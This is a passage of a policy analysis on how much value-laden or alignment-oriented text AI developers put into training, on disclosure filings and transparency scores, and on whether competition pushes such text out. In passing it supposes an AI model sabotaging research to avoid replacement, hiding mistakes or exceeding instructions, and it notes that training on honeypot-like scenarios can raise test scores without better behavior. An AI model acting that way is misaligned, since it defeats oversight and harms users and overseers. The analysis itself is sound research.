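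## What developers disclose about their training data

Except in experiments, it is hard to find out how much value-laden text developers use. Some publish the composition of their pretraining data, but usually under broad headings such as web text, code and mathematics. The companies with the strongest models publish no breakdown. Anthropic has confirmed that it trains its commercial models on documents about its constitution, but has not said how many.

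### Published mixtures

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the more detailed recent breakdowns, for a model trained on about 8 trillion tokens. It lists the share of each language and each category of text at every stage of pretraining. The categories include academic papers, science and engineering text, and instruction-style data (requests with answers). Encyclopedias and news are grouped with other minor categories under "Etc.," so an encyclopedia entry on Kant's argument against lying would probably fall there. The percentages describe the planned mixture. The actual shares may differ slightly because the developers stopped the first stage at 6.4 trillion tokens, after planning for about 8 trillion.

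The chipmaker NVIDIA releases language models along with much of their training data. The largest, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens in 19 categories. Web text, some of it synthetic, made up roughly 9.3 trillion of those tokens, or about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion and 38 percent of the last 5 trillion.

NVIDIA sets the weights by estimating the quality of each source. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on a smaller model in the same family, sources of similar quality get similar weights and better sources get larger ones. The first phase of training favors variety and the second favors quality. NVIDIA does not set the weights by searching for the mix that gives the best score, but it did test how some new datasets affected capability. In a trial on a smaller model, a group of legal datasets raised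 average accuracy on LegalBench, a test of legal skills, from 64.6 to 74.7 percent. NVIDIA also compared many versions of the pretrained Ultra model and kept one with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code.

Unusually, NVIDIA lists a dataset about morality among its pretraining data. The dataset contains multiple-choice questions based on two existing collections, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry, with reasoning added by a language model. NVIDIA's legal data also includes opinions on judicial ethics from the New York courts. Both are normative content, but NVIDIA presents them as ways to improve the model's capabilities. The MMLU benchmark has a subject called moral scenarios, so NVIDIA may have included the morality questions to raise its score. It does not report the morality dataset's size or any measurement of its effect on the model's conduct.

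*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the most detailed breakdown, listing the individual sources in its 100 billion tokens of midtraining. It covers the open models that include the 7-billion-parameter one compared earlier with Tice and colleagues' models. One collection of synthetic mathematics supplied 898 million tokens, or 0.9 percent, and a mix of general reasoning text supplied 1.87 percent. The developers looked for sources that improved particular capabilities, combined them into candidate mixtures, and tested the mixtures partly by fine-tuning models trained on them. The good-conduct documents that Tice and colleagues added late in training would have their own row in a list this detailed, but would be counted in a larger category in a breakdown of a 20-trillion-token run.

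Older breakdowns were much coarser. In 2024, Meta divided the data for its Llama 3 models into general knowledge (about 50 percent), mathematics and reasoning (25 percent), code (17 percent) and multilingual text (8 percent). NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) divided 9 trillion tokens into English text (70 percent), text in other languages (15 percent) and code (15 percent). NVIDIA divided its data more finely in *Nemotron-H* (2025), *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and the two 2026 reports.

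| Report | Date | Categories | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | June 2024 | 3 | |
| *Nemotron-H* | April 2025 | 7 | Separate categories for mathematics, Wikipedia, academic text and instruction-style text, among others |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* | August 2025 | 13 | Web text split into four quality levels and instruction-style text into three subjects |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | December 2025 | 15 | A fifth level of web text, and a second category of code |
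| *Nemotron 3 Super* | April 2026 | 16 | Text from PDF files |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | June 2026 | 19 | Legal text, among others |

NVIDIA names no category for values or safety in these reports. It does not publish a separate share even for the moral questions in the Ultra model's data.

### Text that no category shows

A mixture without a category for values can still contain a lot of text about them. If the Ultra model's web text had the same mix of topics as the corpus that Wettig and colleagues classified, 4.8 percent of it, or about 440 billion tokens, would be about religion. NVIDIA filters its web text differently, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

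Text written for training can be just as hard to identify. Instruction-style data often comes from collections that developers also use in post-training, and these collections may contain refusals or answers to moral questions. NVIDIA, for example, released moral questions in a general collection of instruction-style pretraining data before it listed such questions as a separate dataset. The category names gave no indication that the general collection included them.

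For open models, outsiders can inspect the training data. NVIDIA has published the moral questions and the legal datasets, so anyone can count their tokens. To calculate a dataset's share of training, researchers would also need the weight NVIDIA gave it, because the token count doesn't show how often the model trained on that dataset.

### Anthropic's production models

Kutasov and colleagues give the clearest statement from a closed developer, writing that Anthropic applied their methods to every production model beginning with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic trains on the documents about the constitution before reinforcement learning. Two slightly earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are the only production models it trained on scenarios resembling its honeypot tests. Anthropic considers such training risky because it can improve test results without improving behavior elsewhere.

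Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic's training on synthetic documents counts as pretraining. Those who think it does point out that the documents resemble ordinary pretraining text, that the model learns from them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, and that this happens before reinforcement learning. The term "alignment pretraining" has also covered late additions from the start, since Tice and colleagues used it for documents added during or just after midtraining. Skeptics reply that Anthropic describes no change to the base model's original training text, whereas Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages in theirs. In the published experiments, document training began with a finished base model, and Anthropic calls the method "synthetic document fine-tuning."

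Midtraining is probably the best name for this training, but the term is loosely defined. Whether it applies depends on the amount of text and how strongly each step changes the model, and Anthropic has published neither for its production models. It also does not release base models that outsiders could test. Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 4.7 places alignment with the constitution in post-training, after pretraining on "large, diverse datasets." Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the constitution as part of the training process without naming a stage.

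The classification affects how to estimate the capability loss, because documents in a separate stage only add tokens, while documents in a stage of fixed length displace other text. In either case, a full estimate would require the number of tokens in the documents, the number of passes through them, the amount of replay data and the total token budget. Kutasov and colleagues give token counts only for their experiments.

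Anthropic's other disclosures allow a rough bound on the documents' share of the training text. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), filed for Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. If that model trained on 350 million tokens of the documents, the largest amount tested in the experiments, they would make up less than 0.0035 percent of the total. Production training may use far more, since the benefit was still growing at that amount, but reaching 1 percent would take more than 100 billion tokens.

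Anthropic does not mention constitutional documents in that filing. It lists "synthetic text" as a kind of training text, along with software code and mathematical data, and states that language models produced some of the synthetic data. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A reader could not tell from these documents alone that Anthropic trains on stories about admirable AI systems.

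### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI gives slightly more detail about the purpose of its synthetic data. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes text from specialized models that may provide examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, safety and other aims. OpenAI does not give the amount for any of them, and because the filing covers every stage of training, all the safety examples could belong to post-training. OpenAI also says it filtered its data for "quality and safety," which can change the share of normative text, depending on which pages are removed.

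*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critical review by the European policy organization Open Future, found only very short descriptions of training data in the model cards for Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Both companies have since published the summaries that EU law requires for some of their models.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. The draft is therefore not evidence that Microsoft's current models were trained on such text.

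### The European Union's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning for alignment. For each kind of data, such as text or images, the provider chooses one of three size ranges, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The provider also describes the public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data it used.

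To protect trade secrets, the European Commission does not require developers to disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources" on the form. For synthetic data, they mainly have to name the models that generated the text. A developer could therefore fill in the form correctly without mentioning documents about good conduct.

The form could reveal a little more about text from the web. Large providers are supposed to name the top 10 percent of the websites they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. A researcher could search such a list for religious, legal or philosophical sites, though the names alone would not give each site's weight in the mixture. But *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review of the first summaries by researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that no provider had named specific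 websites.

Providers were slow to file their training data summaries. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty began on August 2, 2025 for new models, and providers have another two years for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2, 2026. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could review only five summaries for *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), and none were from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

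Enforcement seems to have increased disclosure. Providers who do not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by August 7, and its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December. The tracker still lists 46 models that appear to need a summary and have none, including Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that Anthropic trained with its new methods.

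The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The table gives some of the tracker's grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
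| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

In its evaluation of the Anthropic filing, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the lab notes that Anthropic names only one dataset, the public web archive Common Crawl, and does not list the models that generated its synthetic data. These complaints mostly concern copyright and the rights of people whose data developers use, which the law is mainly meant to protect. A developer could address all of them without publishing what share of its training text is about values.

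California also has a disclosure law, AB 2013. According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the law covers the sources and owners of datasets and the number and types of data points. Johnston thinks Anthropic used AI to write its entire disclosure, and argues that the company and its peers do not seem to take the law seriously.

### Measurements of transparency

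Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored AI developers on their openness since 2023. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The drop exaggerates the change in companies' behavior. Stanford CRFM, the research center that runs the index, explains on the index's website that the new edition covers 13 companies, some of them for the first time, and sets a higher standard for several of its 100 indicators. A developer that published the same information in both years could have scored lower in the second. The low score for training data is better evidence than the fall in the average because it does not depend on a comparison between editions.

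A higher score would not necessarily help, since a company can disclose its data sources without giving their proportions. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic's submission to the index, lists public web pages, paid contractors, users who agreed to share their data, and data generated inside the company. Documents about the constitution would presumably belong to the last group, along with any other synthetic text.

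### Trends in the share of normative text

No developer discussed here has published the share of value-laden text for several models using the same definition, so it is unclear whether that share is rising or falling. NVIDIA's reports come closest, but the increase from 3 categories to 19 came largely from splitting existing ones. The moral dataset in the 2026 report is not clear evidence of growth either, because the earlier instruction-style data already contained similar questions.

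The EU filings are too coarse to show a trend. OpenAI reported the same size range, more than 10 trillion tokens of text, for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That answer would be the same even if the amount of text had tripled between the first model and the last, or the share of normative content had halved.

By Anthropic's account, training on constitutional documents became part of its production process between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so at least one leading developer now uses more text written to teach values than it did in early 2025. The total share of value-laden text could still have fallen. If a corpus contains 440 billion tokens about religion, filtering out an extra 0.1 percent of them removes more text than the 350 million tokens in Anthropic's largest experiment. The change in documents about AI conduct matters most for behavior, but those documents are a tiny fraction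 of the normative text in the corpus, so a full count would have to include them along with religious, legal and philosophical pages.

Researchers could measure both for open models. They could run a single topic classifier, like the one Wettig and colleagues trained, over successive versions of a public corpus, weight the results by the published mixture, and count the documents written for training separately. For closed models, only the developers have the data to do this.

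## Whether competition pushes value-laden text out

A developer might want to keep value-laden text in its training data and still drop it for fear that competitors will spend the same tokens on code. The argument that competition squeezes the text out has four steps:

1. Customers and investors compare developers mainly on what their models can do.
2. Value-laden text makes a model less capable.
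3. Buyers cannot easily see the benefit of the text, or much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it.
4. Each developer therefore uses less of the text than it would if its competitors had to use it too.

In a hypothetical market with two developers, competition could push value-laden text out even though both would be better off using it. Each developer that uses the text loses 2 units of profit in sales but prevents scandals, which would bring distrust and regulation on both. Preventing them is worth 1.5 units to each developer. If both use the text, each gains 3 units and loses 2. But whatever the other does, a developer that drops the text saves 2 units and gives up only 1.5, so both drop it and lose the net gain of 1 unit each. If using the text cost 1 unit instead of 2, both would keep it. Competition drives the text out only when its cost to a developer exceeds that developer's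 own share of the benefit.

There is good evidence that developers compete on capability. Published mixture searches leave behavior out of the score, and companies usually keep their pretraining loss secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November 2026 and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

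The same figures suggest that tiny differences in loss do not determine which developer wins customers. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in tokenizer. Still, OpenAI's products improved greatly while its pretraining loss barely changed, so a developer is unlikely to lose many sales over a rise of less than a thousandth of a nat.

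Buyers would also struggle to see the benefit of value-laden text. The stress tests of alignment midtraining showed that models that act very differently can give nearly the same answers in conversation, so a customer trying them out would probably not notice the difference. The argument's weakest claim is that the text makes a model noticeably less capable.

### The cost in days

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a small loss of efficiency is equivalent to a short delay. If a developer needs a fraction x more computation to make up for the text, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

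delay in days = 365 × ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated g in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and measured how far extra computation moved models up that scale within three families of Meta's Llama models. They then compared this with the improvement in leading models that extra computation could not explain. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year.

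Displacing 1 percent of the tokens has about the same effect as shortening the run by 1 percent, so x is about 0.01. The delay is then 365 × ln(1.01) / ln(6), or about two days. The delay is probably shorter for a model trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because the last tokens of such a run improve the model less than the same computation would in a larger model.

The estimate of g is very uncertain, but most plausible values give a delay of a few days at most. The table includes an earlier estimate and a higher one that includes improvements in post-training, both from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

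| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay from losing 1% of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023, cited by MIRI | 3-fold | 3.3 days |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 2.0 days |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the most efficient algorithms | 9-fold | 1.7 days |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 1.3 days |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 0.9 days |

Ho and colleagues give their central estimate a full range of 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. With no progress, a developer could make up the loss only by buying more computation.

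Progress is also uneven. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured gains came from two changes: a new network design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. A developer might therefore wait longer than the average suggests for its next improvement. The gains also depend on scale. For models far smaller than any that leading developers sell, they may have been only 20-fold over ten years, which would turn a 1 percent loss into a delay of 12 days.

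At sixfold progress a year, displacing 10 percent of the tokens would set a developer back 19 days. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the largest dose in the stress tests, 2 billion tokens including replay, would set it back about 40 minutes. A developer that always gives 1 percent of its tokens to such text stays about two days behind where it would have been, and the delay does not grow from one model to the next unless slightly weaker models also slow its research.

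For comparison, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The best available model improved by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is roughly four months of progress. At that pace, which includes growth in computation as well as better algorithms, losing 1 percent of computation sets a model back by only about one day.

### If the benchmark losses are real

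The models Tice and colleagues trained with added documents lost 1.6 benchmark points on average and 4.6 in the worst case, far more than displacement can explain. If such drops were real and persisted in large models, the delay would be much longer.

The capability scale allows a rough conversion. Ho and colleagues model the score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Near a score of 50 percent, where Tice and colleagues' baseline stood, one percentage point corresponds to 0.04/α units of capability. The table assumes α = 1, the value that Ho and colleagues assign to the pronoun test Winogrande to fix their scale.

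| Loss | Computation needed to make it up | Delay, counting better algorithms only | Delay at the overall pace of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 1% more | 2 days | 1 day |
| 1.6 points | 46% more | 11 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 4.6 points | 3 times as much | 7 months | 4 months |

A steeper benchmark would shorten the delays. With α = 3, the delays for the two benchmark losses would be a third as long. Even so, a loss of several points would put a developer weeks or months behind, and the worst case in the table would lower the best model to the level of the tenth best. Few companies would accept such a loss for a benefit their customers cannot see.

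The squeezing argument therefore depends on large interference, and the experiments give only poor evidence of that. A developer that did see a large loss in capability could also keep the text and move it to another training stage, rewrite it or mix in more ordinary text.

### An economic model of safety investment

Whether a developer includes value-laden text also depends on how much of the benefit it can keep. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this with a model in which one AI provider sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking, and these lead to fines or hurt the agency's reputation.

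Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. It bargains with each company over the price of access.
3. Each company decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The companies compete for customers.

If the provider collects n examples and a company collects k, the company's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The second term is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent. It shrinks with more data in the same way as the data term in the Chinchilla formula. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data suits each company's work. If ρ is 0.5, 400 of the provider's examples help a company only as much as 20 of its own, but they help every company at once.

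Each company buys data until another example costs more than it saves. Its target level of safety therefore does not depend on what the provider does, so the company collects less if the provider supplies more. Suppose the target is 100 examples, there are 80 companies, and an example costs the same for everyone. If the provider collects 400, each company adds 80 of its own.

With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription fee, the provider can recover only half of what its data saves the companies, so it stops at 400 examples. Collecting 1,600 would be cheaper overall. The provider would collect 1,200 more, but each company would then need only 60 of its own, and together the companies would collect 1,600 fewer. In this range, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but does not make the chatbots less safe, because the companies fill the gap. With enough customers, the provider's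 data alone can exceed the companies' target. The companies then add nothing, so any shortfall by the provider reduces safety.

Competition gives the companies a reason not to squeeze out value-laden text. A company with fewer accidents can take customers from its competitors, so each invests more in safety than would maximize their combined profit. But competition also lowers profits and leaves each company with less to gain from lower costs, which limits this effect. Tsoy also argues that adding more AI providers would mainly lower the price of access without changing the investment in safety. This holds only if switching between providers is difficult, because otherwise they would undercut each other until none earned a profit.

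These results depend on several assumptions, and the most important one here is that safety data never makes the chatbot less useful. Tsoy puts any unavoidable trade-off between safety and usefulness into the constant a, and more data only brings the chatbot closer to the best compromise. This assumption removes the main premise of the squeezing argument, so Tsoy's model cannot show that competition would protect text that lowers capability. If the data did make the chatbot worse, the effect would resemble a higher price for data that rises with the number of companies using the chatbot.

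Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only everyday accidents, where the company using the AI bears the harm. This assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad advice better than a model that sabotages research to avoid being replaced. The company may never notice such sabotage, and much of the harm could fall on people who are not its customers. The market is therefore more likely to pay for text that teaches a model to be careful with a customer's money than for text that teaches it to accept being shut down.

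### How developers have behaved

None of the technical reports or filings discussed above describes a developer cutting value-laden text from its training mixture to protect capability. This is only weak evidence that competition doesn't push such text out, because developers rarely publish the reasons for their mixtures and could drop the text without outsiders noticing. The available evidence concerns related decisions about computation and the pace of development.

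The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but dissolved the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the work who said the team never received anything close to that share. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later put the figure at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

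According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but its leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. The pledge was also vague. One source was never told whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. The team published some research, but the sources said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI did not comment to Kahn, and has since described the pledge as a commitment to safety research in general.

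OpenAI's handling of its pledge shows that a leading developer under commercial pressure can neglect a public promise about safety. But the pledge was for a fifth of a large stock of computing power, to be used for research that was not expected to improve the next product. Value-laden text needs a small fraction of one training run and can affect the next model a company sells. The lack of outside checks is a greater risk to this text. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was keeping its pledge, and nobody outside a developer can check its share of value-laden text if that share is unpublished.

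Developers have also said that competition limits what they can do alone. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would pause development only if other leading companies verifiably did the same. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects that its figures, including how it divides its computing power, would change if developers coordinated on a slower pace. Its chief executive, Amodei, has continued to call for such coordination, most recently in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Meanwhile, an independent monitoring group estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

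These statements support the general idea that companies hesitate to slow down alone. They are weaker evidence about training text, because a pause could delay a company by months, and a company that refuses that delay may still accept one of two days.

One coordination proposal would nearly remove the competitive disadvantage of displaced tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's idea that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer that had given 1 percent of its tokens to value-laden text could then train for 1 percent longer and stop at the same limit as everyone else. It would pay for the extra computation but would not have a weaker base model. However, pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement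 learning, so companies could still compete in post-training, and text that interfered with skills learned there would still be a disadvantage.

The agreement that developers have signed is less specific. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. Audits might make it harder for a company to drop a safety measure quietly, but only if the auditors looked at the training data.

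The strongest evidence against the idea that competition pushes value-laden text out is that Anthropic trains its production models on documents about its constitution. It adopted this training while its development was speeding up and it was competing with OpenAI and Google for the same customers. The amount of text may be too small to affect capability. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so a competitor might choose differently. But its example shows that a developer can use some value-laden text and remain among the leaders.

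Customers give developers another reason to keep value-laden text. Many companies hesitate to use AI agents because they doubt that the agents are reliable and secure. An agent with access to a company's email and payments can do expensive damage if it hides a mistake or exceeds its instructions. Honesty about errors makes the product more useful to these buyers, so a developer that can demonstrate it should be able to sell more. This demand gives developers more reason to include text about conduct at work than moral philosophy or stories about how an AI system should treat people who will never be its customers.

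### Scarce inputs other than tokens

Even if the tokens use almost none of the training budget, competition could push the text out by making other resources, such as time, scarce. At sixfold yearly progress, delaying a release by one week is equivalent to losing about 3.5 percent of the training computation. A developer that delayed a model by a week to check the documents' effects would therefore lose more than if the documents had displaced 1 percent of the tokens.

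Testing value-laden text can also take far more computation than training on it. To measure the effect of documents included from the start of pretraining, a developer would ideally train the full model twice, once with them and once without. If the documents made up 1 percent of the tokens, the second run would take a hundred times as much computation as training on them. Smaller models take less, but five pairs of trial runs, with each run using a hundredth of the final run's computation, would still use 10 percent of the budget. The developer would then have to assume that the results carried over to the large model.

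Feedback from pretraining is slow as well. The benefit of Minder and colleagues' inserted comments depended on post-training, so a developer can't properly judge such comments until post-training is finished. A company that starts a large pretraining run every six months gets two trials a year. If it adds documents after pretraining instead, it can try a new version within days.

Competition may affect when developers add value-laden text more than whether they use it. A team in a hurry will prefer to add it late in training because it can test and fix late documents quickly. This is a disadvantage if early text has effects that late text cannot produce, as Minder and colleagues' results on moral dilemmas suggest.

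Staff and computing power for this work usually have to come from the same budget as other safety research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work accounted for about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Within a budget of that size, trial runs for pretraining documents compete with monitoring, testing and better post-training data. A safety team could have good reasons to decide against the documents without any pressure from colleagues working on capability.

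The computing power could also come from outside research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays them. In simulations where development at full speed had a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, doing safety research with computing power taken from customers, mostly early on, reduced the chance to 51 percent. Cutting capability research as well reduced it by less than one more percentage point.

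The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, and the model does not cover training text. But a developer adding documents has the same choice. It can keep all of its ordinary text, train slightly longer and temporarily serve customers a little less. Staff time is harder to make up this way, because a developer can move computers over from serving customers more easily than it can move people who know how to write and test such documents.
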